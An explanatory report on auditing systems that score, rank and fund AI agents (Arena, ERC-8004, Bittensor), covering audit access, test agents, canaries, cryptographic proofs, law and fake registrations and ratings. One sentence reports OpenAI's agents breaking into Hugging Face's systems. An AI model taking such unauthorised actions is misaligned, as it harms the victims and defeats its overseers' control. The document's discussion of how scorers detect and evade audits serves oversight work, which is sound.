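# Auditing automated systems that score, rank and fund AI agents

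## How AI agents are scored, ranked and paid by machine

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in several steps with little human direction. A language model picks an action, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next one. An agent can search a company's files, write and test code, or order goods and pay for them. Arena (2026), a company that ranks AI systems, treats an agent as a model together with a "harness", the surrounding software that gives the model its tools. The same model can run in several harnesses, so an agent's score does not measure the model alone. Arena compared 21 pairings of model and harness on coding work and found that the choice of harness could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar.

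There are many AI agents, and they produce more work than people can read, so software now does much of the scoring. A *scoring system* is the whole chain of programs and rules that turns records of agents' work into scores, ranks and allocations, where an allocation may be money, work, computing power or a trusted badge. The *scorer* is the organisation or protocol that runs the scoring system. The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs a scored agent. An *audit* is a systematic check of the scoring system in which someone compares the scores with evidence and reports the result to people who can act on it. An *oversight body* is a regulator, court, board or appointed auditor with the right to conduct an audit.

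### The five stages

A scoring system records work, grades it, aggregates the grades, allocates resources based on the result, and occasionally recalibrates. For example, Tern is a hypothetical agent that matches suppliers' invoices to a firm's payments. It finds clients through an online marketplace that scores every agent monthly and gives a bookkeeping contract to each one that scores 90 or more.

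For each job, the marketplace first stores the client's request, the steps Tern took and the finished ledger. Tern accepted eleven jobs this month. One client cancelled halfway, and the marketplace drops cancelled jobs, so ten remain.

A *grader* then marks each piece of work. The grader can be an automatic test, a client, another agent, or an *AI judge*, which is a language model that marks the output of other AI systems. This marketplace uses an AI judge, which gives Tern's ten jobs 96, 94, 91, 95, 88, 97, 93, 62, 95 and 92 out of 100.

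The *aggregation rule* is the formula that combines many grades into one score. Here it is the mean. The marks add up to 903, so Tern scores 90.3.

The *allocation rule* turns the score into something of value. Tern clears the threshold of 90 and wins the contract. A rival with 89.9 gets nothing, although the two agents' totals over ten jobs differ by only four marks out of 1,000.

*Recalibration* is any change to the grader, the tasks, the formula or the scale that alters scores without new work by the agents. A month later, the marketplace installs a newer version of its AI judge and re-marks the stored jobs with it. Eight marks stay the same, but the 88 becomes 84 and the 91 becomes 87. The total falls to 895 and the mean to 89.5, so Tern loses the contract.

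Tern's operator will blame the new judge, with some reason, but an older scoring error could have mattered more. Suppose the 62 was a mistake because the judge misread a date format, and the job deserved 92. Without that error, Tern's mean would have been 93.3 before the change of judge and 92.5 after it, and the contract would never have been in danger. The error lowered the mean by 3 points, while the recalibration lowered it by only 0.8. The marketplace's other scoring choices matter as much. If it had counted the cancelled job as a zero, Tern would have scored 82.1 and never won the contract. If it had used the median instead of the mean, Tern would have scored 93.5 both before and after the change. An auditor who looks at only one stage can easily find a real fault and still miss the one that decided the outcome.

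On 12 October 2026, Arena changed how its agent ranking treats failed computer commands, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It replaced a set of fixed rules for spotting the failures with an AI judge and changed the formula at the same time, and many models shifted in the ranking.

Few real systems lay out all five stages in one place. An exception is the scheme that Stone (2026), in *SwarmScore V1*, put forward for the company SwarmSync.AI, in a draft that lapsed in September 2026. The records are an agent's browser tasks and its sales over the past 90 days. A task either passes verification or fails, and a sale either settles or ends in a dispute or refund. The formula offers up to 400 points for tasks and up to 600 for sales. It multiplies the success rate by a volume factor, which climbs to 1 at 100 tasks and at 50 sales, so that a newcomer with one lucky success does not come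 out on top. Stone's worked example has an agent that passes 76 of 80 tasks and settles 38 of 40 sales:

- tasks: 400 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 304
- sales: 600 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 456

The sum is 760. Stone's sample certificate shows 759 because one of its fields lists 455 points for sales and another lists 456. A one-point difference does little harm here, but the score sets the share of a buyer's payment that the marketplace holds back until delivery. On a $1,000 order, the marketplace would hold about $393 for this agent and the full $1,000 for an agent with a score of zero. A change to the formula requires a public proposal, 30 days of comment, a vote and a 90-day introduction period.

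### Four kinds of scoring system

Preference leaderboards rank AI systems by what their users like. Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was formerly called LMArena, runs a very large one. In its original format, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked agents. Its software randomly picks a model to run each session, then collects several signals: whether the user approved the result, whether praise outnumbered complaints, whether the agent acted on corrections, how quickly it recovered from a failed command, and whether it tried to use a tool that does not exist. Arena has since revised these signals, most recently in a notice dated 18 November 2026. The grading is done partly by people and partly by programs that read the session's log.

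Users gave Arena's agents 160,480 tasks in one week around the launch. Arena counted ten separate arenas and hundreds of models in April 2026, and LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* reports 50 million votes cast between May 2025 and January 2026. The laboratories that build the models have reputation and sales at stake, and Arena has a financial stake too. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports annual revenue of $100 million at June's rate. Arena makes its money by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses, and LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models it ranks, among the firms it works with.

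An open reputation registry is a public record in which almost anyone can rate an agent. The main example is ERC-8004, which runs on blockchains, ledgers that many computers keep in sync and no single owner can rewrite. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in *ERC-8004* so that agents from different organisations could find and assess one another without having dealt with each other before. According to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*, the authors are from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google.

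*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) was the first full study of the registry in use. An identity registry gives each agent an identifier that it keeps across marketplaces. A reputation registry stores clients' ratings. Each rating is a number with two free-text tags for what it measures, such as uptime or success rate. The software rejects ratings from the accounts that control the agent. A client can revoke a rating, but the record of it stays. A third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, had no live deployment during the study.

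An agent stands to gain or lose work from strangers, human or machine. Payment happens elsewhere, and De Rossi and colleagues expected outside services to do much of the aggregation, so several parties carry out the five stages and no single company is responsible for all of them. Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registrations and more than 150,000 ratings on three blockchains from the launch on 29 January 2026 to 13 May. Only 3 to 15 per cent of the registrations, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file with a live service address.

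Token networks pay for work according to its score. Bittensor was the largest such project by market value when Lui and Sun studied it in *Bittensor Protocol* (2025). It consists of separate markets, or subnets, for different kinds of machine work, such as answering prompts, translating and storing files. "Miners" do the work and "validators" score it. At fixed intervals, the network's software combines the scores, giving more weight to validators who have deposited more of the network's currency, and pays out newly created coins. This calculation determines a miner's entire income from the network. Many miners are plain model services rather than full agents, but their work goes through the same stages as Tern's.

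Lui and Sun found 121,567 accounts in 64 active Bittensor subnets between March 2023 and 12 February 2025. Of these, 106,839 had served as miners and 37,642 as validators. Some were both, because an account can mine in one subnet and validate in another. They put the market value of Bittensor's currency at about $2.12 billion. An upgrade the day after their data end changed how the network divides new coins among the subnets, so the figures apply to Bittensor under its older rules.

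The remaining kind of system chooses directly between agents or models. A company may test several candidates on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a method for marking the answers) or ask an AI judge to compare their work, then give the job to the winner. A *router* makes this choice for every request, so a model's past scores decide how much work it gets. Arena's *Introducing Max* describes a router that uses more than 5 million user votes to send each prompt to the model most likely to handle it well. In February 2026, Arena announced that a fast version would become the default in its direct chat.

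Max then entered Arena's ranking and took first place. Arena's voters had also supplied the data behind the router, so an auditor would want to know how much new information the ranking adds. *RouterArena* (2025), a separate platform, ranks routers, which are themselves scoring systems, by testing them on questions from many fields at several levels of difficulty. Since 30 July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*, Arena has also offered rankings graded by reward models instead of people. These programs learn from past votes to predict which answer users would prefer. It is hard to say how many automated systems score or choose agents, because a company that picks its agents with a private test has little reason to disclose it.

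### What an audit asks, and who carries it out

An evaluator gives Tern more invoices to find out how good it is. An auditor of the marketplace examines the ten stored jobs, the ten marks, the mean, the threshold of 90 and the change of judge to find out whether the scores are good enough for the way the marketplace uses them. Tern could be an excellent bookkeeper with a poor score, and a scorer that places most agents correctly can still be wrong about the few near the threshold, where an error can decide whether an agent gets a contract.

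A score can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. Someone who picks a chatbot from a leaderboard risks wasting an afternoon and can switch. SwarmScore determines how much of a buyer's money is withheld from an agent until delivery, yet Stone concedes that the score does not measure honesty, safety or breadth of skill. The formula also counts sales without regard to their value, so an agent could build its score on small orders and then get a low holdback on a large one. Stone lists this kind of low-value, high-volume trading among the known attacks. A buyer who has the transaction data can recompute the score and confirm the 760 points, but this does not show whether 760 points justify handing over most of the money early.

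If an oversight body tested the agents itself instead of examining the scorer, its tests would amount to another scoring system, with a grader and a threshold that also need checking. Tern's operator would not learn from them why the marketplace's score was wrong. Direct testing can still be worthwhile for a handful of agents.

Audits also differ in who does the work. In an internal audit, the scorer's own staff check the system. They can see everything, including records no outsider would get, but they work for the organisation whose mistakes they are looking for. Scorers publish some of these findings. In May 2026, Arena reported that votes from one new source favoured the model on the left of the screen, and that it had corrected several rankings for this. In a commissioned audit, the scorer hires an outsider, who has a separate reputation to protect, but the scorer normally still sets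 the scope and the fee, and often decides what is published. An audit is independent when the scorer neither chooses nor pays the auditor and cannot withhold the findings.

Auditors who are independent of the scorer may still have other interests. Xiong and colleagues, most of them at universities, could study ERC-8004 without anyone's permission because the ledger is public. They sent their findings to the team behind the proposal and took its comments into account. Lui and Sun also used public data, but both are affiliated with FLock.io, a decentralised AI company, which is relevant when weighing their criticism of a larger project in the same field.

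Both teams would also have struggled to audit a marketplace like Tern's, which keeps its jobs and scores on private servers. An outsider without legal powers could open an account, submit a few jobs and watch how the scores change, while the marketplace's own staff could rerun the scoring for the whole month. An oversight body with a legal right to the records can have nearly as much access as the staff and still be independent of the marketplace.

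## What the auditor may demand and which methods each level of access allows

If an oversight body asks Tern's marketplace whether its ranking is fair, the marketplace can say yes and nobody can prove otherwise, because the word covers too much. Tern's operator may mean that the AI judge misread a date. A rival may object to the threshold of 90, and a client may have hired the top agent and received a bad ledger. The auditor first has to break "fair" up into claims that a particular piece of evidence could show to be false. For a scoring system there are at least four:

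- The records are complete. Every job that the rules count is in the store, once, under the right agent. One finished job that is missing refutes this.
- The grader is equally accurate for every group of agents. The fault to look for is *differential error*, meaning grader error whose rate depends on which agent did the work. A judge that misreads one date format does little to the ranking if every agent meets that format equally often, and a lot if only Tern's clients use it.
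- The published formula is the one that runs. Anyone who puts the stored marks through it gets the stored scores.
- The payout follows the score. No agent below 90 holds a contract, and no agent with 90 or more went without one.

For Tern, the first claim depends on whether the published rules exclude cancelled jobs.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that the marketplace runs the formula it published, and decides in advance how strong the evidence against it must be. The presumption determines who has the burden of proof. If the oversight body presumes that the records are complete, a gap doesn't count against the marketplace until someone shows that a real job is missing. If it presumes that they are incomplete, the marketplace has to account for every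 gap. Checking the formula requires little statistics, because one score that nobody can reproduce is enough to raise a query. Checking accuracy across groups requires a sample of jobs, because it involves comparing rates.

### Is outside access enough?

Most writing on audit access concerns AI models, but its terms also apply to scoring systems, with some changes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access opens the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set by training). Outside-the-box access covers source code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

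Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough. An auditor cannot try every possible input, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the tests can change the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw. An outsider also cannot examine the parts of a system separately, which is a serious handicap with a scoring system. Tern's 90.3, for example, came from an exclusion rule, ten marks and a mean. If the score is wrong, an auditor who sees only the final number cannot tell which of these caused the error.

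Cen and Alur ask for less access. They want black-box access as the minimum for every audit because the evidence clearly comes from the system under test, the method works whatever is inside the system, and an auditor can repeat it with few resources. They concede that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, and differ only over which claims need evidence beyond the system's outputs.

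Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors to carry out audit tasks and varied each detector's access to the audited model, number of queries and size. One task was to estimate the gap between two groups in the model's average predictions. With reasonably large detectors, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Another task was to detect faked answers, where the developer had returned the model's response to a different input. Detectors given only the model's yes-or-no outputs did no better than chance, however many queries they had. Access to the model's raw score and inner layers raised the average result from 0.50 (chance) to roughly 0.7, where 1 is perfect.

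These were small models with five inputs each, and none was a scoring system, but the contrast makes sense for one. An honest scorer's outputs show how it treats two groups on average, so an auditor who wants to measure this mainly needs more outputs, but a dishonest scorer produces outputs selected to look right. In a third task, detecting lies by large language models, detectors with full access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds. An auditor with deep access and a tool for detecting one type of cheating may still miss another type.

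### Published scores

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes five designs for auditing internet platforms: reading the code, surveying users, scraping (downloading pages automatically), creating fake users, and recruiting real people as testers. An auditor with only public access can use surveys and scraping. Surveys are weaker than scraping because people misremember what a platform showed them, and a sample with few members of the affected group will miss the harm.

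*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows how much an auditor can learn by scraping. Its researchers collected public samples of Arena's contests from January to March 2025 and compared them with Arena's stated policies. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of contests, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3 per cent. The researchers judged that these rates were often inconsistent with Arena's published rule for choosing models. They also counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing without any notice from Arena, compared with 47 that Arena had officially retired. Part of the research used models from Cohere, a developer that Arena ranks, so the researchers had an interest in the result.

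Evidence of this kind can show that a scorer broke a published rule, but it rarely explains why. For example, an outsider can see that a model has stopped appearing on Arena, but not whether Arena or the model's owner withdrew it. Published scores also don't show whether the marks behind them were right. How much an outsider can recompute depends on what the scorer publishes. The ledger behind ERC-8004 contains every rating, whereas Tern's marketplace shows the public one number per agent.

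### Test agents

A test agent is one that the auditor enters into the scoring system to see how the scorer treats it. The method comes from studies of discrimination, and Sandvig and colleagues trace it to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s. In a later variant, researchers send employers pairs of job applications that differ only in a name that suggests the applicant's race, and compare the replies. An auditor can likewise enter one agent twice, under the names of a large and a small operator chosen at random. Any difference in the scores then comes from how the scorer treats the two entries or from chance.

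*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a real test of this sort. In March 2025 its researchers entered two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, so the ranges overlap and the gap is no evidence of favouritism, but it does show that chance alone could move a model several places. The researchers stopped at two copies because each extra one took up Arena volunteers' time.

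Test agents are also good for checking a grader, because the auditor can decide what is in the work. One ledger might contain a deliberate error, and another might be correct but use an unusual date format. The correct ledger would have exposed the fault behind Tern's 62. If the marketplace shows only a monthly score, the auditor needs several months or several accounts to work out the score a single ledger received.

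Sandvig and colleagues warn that fake accounts put false data into the platform, may break its terms of service, and could be illegal under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They preferred to recruit real people as testers. For agents, the auditor would ask ordinary operators to enter work on its behalf, which would also make the tests harder to recognise.

### When the scorer recognises the tests

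A new account with no history that submits 400 jobs in a week looks like an audit. The scorer will often know about the audit anyway, because regulators usually announce them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself, and deleted what came up. The regulators' searches then returned fewer scam advertisements than they would have under Meta's general policing of scams.

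It takes very little cheating to pass a test like this. Suppose an auditor submits 400 jobs, half from agents of large operators and half from agents of small ones, and will fail the marketplace if the pass rates of the two groups differ by more than a set tolerance. The true gap is one percentage point over the tolerance. Godinot and colleagues prove that the scorer must change at least

*(excess gap) × (number of jobs in the smaller group)*

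verdicts, which here is 0.01 × 200 = 2. If only 40 of the 400 jobs came from small operators, one changed verdict could be enough.

The auditor can plant *canaries*, test jobs whose ordinary mark is already known, perhaps because someone submitted the same work earlier through a normal account. If the scorer changes *m* of *n* verdicts, and each of *k* canaries goes unrecognised with probability *q*, the chance of catching the scorer is

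1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With two changes in 400 jobs, five canaries and *q* = 0.8, that is about 2 per cent.

Godinot and colleagues therefore hide the test jobs in a larger batch. The scorer marks, say, 2,000 jobs and sends a digital fingerprint of the marks, so that it cannot alter them later. The auditor then looks up 400 of the marks by *private information retrieval*, a form of encrypted lookup that keeps the scorer from learning which entries the auditor read. By their formula, the scorer would have to change about 220 marks to be 95 per cent sure of passing, and five canaries would catch that about 37 per cent of the time. But the 220 comes from a cautious bound and is more than the scorer needs. A scorer that accepted roughly even odds of passing, at best, could change ten marks, and the canaries would then be as weak as before.

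As another defence, the auditor can keep some knowledge private. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), this knowledge is an expectation of what honest answers look like. The platform has to guess which changes to its answers will seem natural, and a wrong guess exposes the platform. For an agent marketplace, the private knowledge could be a set of *reference labels*, which are verdicts on single pieces of work from a more trusted source, such as an expert.

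The more general remedy is to compare the test results with records of ordinary business. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold if the platform knows the auditor's queries and the measure of fairness, and the auditor sees only the answers the platform supplies for the audit. Sending more queries does not help, so the auditor needs another source of data that the platform does not control.

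This other source can be imperfect. In one experiment, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues matched the two sources with a method that was right 94.2 per cent of the time. An honest platform would therefore produce mismatches in 5.8 per cent of comparisons, or about 7 in 127. If the platform had altered a tenth of its answers, the rate would rise to 0.1 × 0.942 + 0.9 × 0.058, or 14.6 per cent, which is about 19 in 127. With 127 comparisons among 750 queries, the team detected manipulation 70 per cent of the time. The error rate of the matching must come from outside the platform, because the platform could overstate it to excuse mismatches caused by its own cheating.

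At Tern's marketplace, an auditor could take stored jobs from ordinary agents, change the names and submit the same work through test agents. If the copies earn clearly better marks than the originals, the marketplace may be treating the test agents differently. AI judges can give the same work different marks on different days, so the auditor first has to measure that variation without relying on the marketplace's own figure. The auditor also has to check the stored marks against the operators' own copies to confirm that they are the marks operators received at the time.

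### Raw records

Raw records consist of the client's request, the log of the agent's actions, each mark, the version of the grader and formula in use, and the reason for every exclusion. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) places logs and action traces in the grey-box category, and describes outside regulators as typical black-box investigators who need the owner's cooperation to gain more access. With the records, an auditor can recompute every score, match scores to contracts, and ask an expert to re-mark old jobs.

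None of these methods works if the records are incomplete. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) ran two controlled accounts on social media during two election periods and saved everything that appeared in their feeds. They then requested the same posts through the research interfaces of TikTok and Meta. Data was systematically missing because the platforms limited what researchers could retrieve, removed descriptive fields and restricted how the interfaces could be used. A researcher with only the official data could not have detected the gaps.

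A scorer can also choose a flattering sample on purpose. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes ways to build a sample that looks fair yet stays statistically close to the biased data it came from, and tests that may detect the difference. The auditor is safer asking for the full index of jobs and drawing the sample from it. The index needs checking too, and the best evidence comes from outside the marketplace. For example, Tern's operator knows that it accepted eleven jobs, and the clients have receipts.

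An auditor can obtain records from a scorer only if the scorer kept them. *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026), an opinion article about shops for agent add-ons, proposes requiring these shops to be able to show what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it stopped, with logs that an independent reviewer can sample. The proposal does not cover scoring. A similar duty for scorers would have to add the mark, the version of the judge and the formula, so that an auditor could learn why Tern scored 62 as well as what it did.

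### Code, weights and the right to rerun

The auditor of a scoring system needs its code, its records, and permission to run the code on those records, because reading the code may not be enough to show what it does. Sandvig and colleagues give the example of Reddit, a discussion site that published most of its ranking code. Expert programmers argued in public about what one part of it did, and made progress by running data through it.

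*Replay* means rerunning the scoring system on stored records with one input or rule changed. The auditor should first rerun it with nothing changed. If Tern's original month scores 90.3, the auditor probably has the right code. If it scores 89.5, the marketplace has supplied the newer judge. The auditor can then change one mark or rule at a time and see whether Tern still wins the contract.

An exact rerun requires the same version of the AI judge that gave the original marks. Many scorers rent their judge from a model developer, and if the developer has withdrawn that version, the marketplace cannot restore it. The auditor can then use the stored marks to rerun everything after the grading stage. Access to the judge's weights matters mainly when the scorer trained the judge itself. An auditor who has the weights can run the judge without going through the scorer's interface, where staff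 might intervene.

Scorers object that auditors could leak their code or their clients' data, and that agents' operators could use the formula to inflate their scores. The second risk is real, and Reddit kept part of its voting code secret to prevent that kind of manipulation. But an auditor can inspect a formula without publishing it. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests on the developer's own servers, or write tests using a mock version of the system and submit them to be run on the real one. They also suggest letting auditors work in secure rooms at the developer's premises, and cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites.

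Auditors who work on site may still face limits on what they can run and publish. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Before accepting an offer of "full access", an oversight body should therefore settle the questions, the time allowed, and the auditors' rights to run the systems and publish their findings.

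### Cryptographic proof

A scorer that refuses to open its records could still prove that it ran the stated formula on them. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, one party convinces another that a calculation is correct without revealing the data in it. Tern's marketplace would first publish a digital fingerprint of the ten marks, which would keep them secret but prevent the marketplace from changing them later without detection. It would then publish the score of 90.3 with a proof that this is the mean of the fingerprinted marks. Anyone could check the proof, and the chance of a false score passing would be negligible.

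The proof would still be valid if the marks included the wrong 62 and left out the eleventh job. It shows only that the formula ran on some fixed set of numbers, so the auditor needs the records to check whether those numbers are true and complete. If operators each received a fingerprint of their own marks at the time of grading, they could at least confirm that the marketplace used those marks.

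Godinot and colleagues list several protocols that use such proofs to check the fairness of a model or of its training, but note that these protocols need the audited company's active cooperation and can require a lot of computation. Proving that a mean of ten numbers is correct is far easier than proving the output of a large AI judge, so a scorer might reasonably prove that it combined the grades correctly and leave the grading itself to other checks. Secure hardware, which runs a program in a sealed part of a chip, could cover the judge as well, but then the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

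| Claim | Method | Access needed | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records are complete | Match the scorer's index of jobs with operators' copies and clients' receipts | Raw records and an outside source | Jobs missing from both sources |
| The grader is equally accurate for every group | Submit work with known faults, or have experts re-mark stored jobs | Test accounts, or raw records | Special treatment of tests; mistakes by the experts |
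| An agent's score does not depend on who runs it | Enter identical agents under different operators' names | Test accounts | Chance differences; recognition of the tests |
| Test agents get ordinary treatment | Resubmit stored jobs through test agents and compare the marks | Test accounts and raw records | Variation in the judge; records altered earlier |
| The published formula is the one that runs | Recompute scores from stored marks, rerun the code unchanged, or check a cryptographic proof | Marks, code or a published fingerprint | Wrong or missing marks |
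| The payout follows the score | Compare scores at the time of each decision with contracts and payments | Raw records of allocations | Deals made outside the system |

### What the law lets an auditor demand

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outsiders' access to leading AI systems still depended on the developer's discretion and was often limited to black-box queries. Several laws now give regulators broader access, although legislators wrote them with other targets in mind.

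The EU's Digital Services Act grants the strongest powers for this purpose. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. Cen and Alur note that fines for breaching the Act can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Under Article 40, regulators can demand data and an explanation of how a platform's algorithms work, and approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks. These articles apply to a scorer of agents only if the scoring is part of a service that the European Commission has designated as very large, and a specialist marketplace like Tern's would be too small.

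Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, if necessary with access to its source code. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators and links them to the EU's code of practice for such models. The Commission's powers apply to the company that built the model behind an AI judge, but not to a marketplace that only rents the model, and they give nobody a right to Tern's ten marks.

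American measures offer less, and none of the four described here gives an oversight body a right to inspect a scorer of agents. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, but it protects human candidates, not agents. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but according to Goyal and colleagues, that category is so narrow that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed a register of AI auditors but would not open any scorer's records. The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and deals with the companies' own controls.

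The remaining powers are more general. In a lawsuit, a court can order a scorer to produce records, and a consumer protection agency can investigate false claims about a ranking. Bouzoukas suggests that public bodies should write record-keeping duties into their contracts when they buy services that use agents. Large clients of a marketplace could do the same and add a right to rerun the scoring.

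There is an old precedent for regulating a ranking directly. Sandvig and colleagues describe SABRE, a flight reservation system that American Airlines owned and many travel agents used. Agents tended to book the first flight on the list, and American made sure that its own flights were often at the top. Its president told Congress that this was why it had built the system. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board required every reservation system to give anyone who asked the criteria it used to order flights and the weight of each. Such a rule would let Tern's operator check the calculation behind the 90.3, but the operator would still need the job record to contest the 62.

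## Checking which agents are real and who rated them

Suppose Tern's marketplace lists 2,000 agents and Tern ranks 200th, in the top 10 per cent. An auditor then finds that 1,500 of those agents, all ranked below Tern, are empty registrations that have never done a job. Tern is still 200th among the 500 working agents, but that is only the top 40 per cent. "Top 10 per cent" would mislead clients even if every mark and formula were correct. The auditor therefore has to establish who is in the ranking and who supplied the ratings before checking any score.

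A name in a register proves little about the agent behind it. One operator can register thousands of agents. An owner can sell an identity along with its good ratings, or replace the model behind it with a cheaper one at any time. The clients who rate an agent may also be agents, possibly run by the same operator.

The ERC-8004 registry shows how large these problems can get. The figures below, from Xiong and colleagues, cover the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to 13 May 2026. A wallet is an account on a blockchain.

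| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Wallets that gave ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without payment proof or a task link | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
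| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of flagged raters | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

### Counting live agents

After registering an agent, the owner can add a link to a file that describes the agent and lists the addresses where it offers services. 53 per cent of agents on Ethereum and 37 per cent on Base never got a link. Most BSC agents had a valid file, but few of those files listed a service. Across the three blockchains, roughly 12,000 of 173,473 registrations had a valid file that listed a service.

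Even 12,000 may be too many. Xiong and colleagues describe the service addresses as live in their abstract, but their classification requires only that an agent's file list one. A stricter test is whether the agent's own website has a file at a standard location. They found one for 1.9 per cent of agents on Base, 1.2 per cent on Ethereum and almost none on BSC. Some working agents have no such file, so the true number probably lies between the two counts. De Rossi and colleagues left it to the registry's users to check that a web domain belongs to the agent that claims it.

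Many links also don't work. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, examined the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum and found that 2,144 had a link, but only 72 of those links led to a readable file. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports that about 95 per cent of some 34,000 agents on Ethereum had no client on record.

An auditor should first decide what counts as a live agent. One workable test is to send each listed address a small, harmless job and see whether a relevant answer comes back, repeating this on several days because a single failure could be an outage. The auditor can then report how many agents are registered, how many list a service and how many answered. Xiong and colleagues accept that reserving a name for later is legitimate, but recommend that the registry adopt one standard test and hide inactive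 agents from searches.

The count also needs a date, because registrations can grow quickly. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains in data updated to 1 September 2026. BSC had 324,450 of them, more than three times its total in May.

### Grouping agents by operator

On Ethereum and Base, 1 per cent of wallets hold more than half of the agents. Ownership looks much more even on BSC, but it may not be, because one person can open any number of wallets. The same description, of an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent", appears on 49,187 agents, nearly all on BSC. Shen and colleagues found an average of 1.2 registrations per wallet there. They consider this consistent with "airdrop farming", in which people open many wallets to collect the free tokens that projects give to early users.

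On Avalanche, a smaller blockchain, Shen and colleagues found the reverse, with 54 wallets registering an average of 33.5 agents each. A limit on registrations per wallet would restrain these owners but not someone with thousands of wallets. Shen and colleagues also say that registration fees would not work against owners who put many agents in one wallet. This is less convincing, since a fee on every registration costs an owner the same per agent regardless of the number of wallets.

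An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and treat every large holder of identities as one operator. Some large holders are platforms that may run none of the agents they register. A wallet associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different wallets. Olas, another platform, keeps 605 identities in a shared account, each linked to a separate service.

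Identities change hands often. Liu counted 1,961 transfers, involving 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents, in about two weeks. Many of these may have been platforms handing identities to their users rather than selling them. Either way, the registry clears the payment address but the ratings stay with the identity. In the public discussion of the proposal by De Rossi and colleagues, a critic objected that a rated agent might not perform the same after a sale. To address this, an auditor can split the agent's record at each transfer and check whether its work under the new owner matches the old ratings.

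To find agents run by the same operator, the auditor can look for shared owners, payment addresses and servers, and for agents registered in the same transaction. A shared description is weaker evidence, because unrelated customers of one platform may all use its template. A private marketplace like Tern's has better evidence, such as the bank account that receives each agent's earnings. The auditor should keep confirmed links separate from suspected ones and check whether counting the suspected ones changes the ranking.

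### Matching ratings to transactions

A rating is worth little if the rater never used the agent. ERC-8004 lets raters attach a proof of payment or a reference to a task, but it does not require or check either. Among ratings whose supporting file Xiong and colleagues could open, 95.4 per cent on Ethereum, 98.7 per cent on Base and 100 per cent on BSC had neither.

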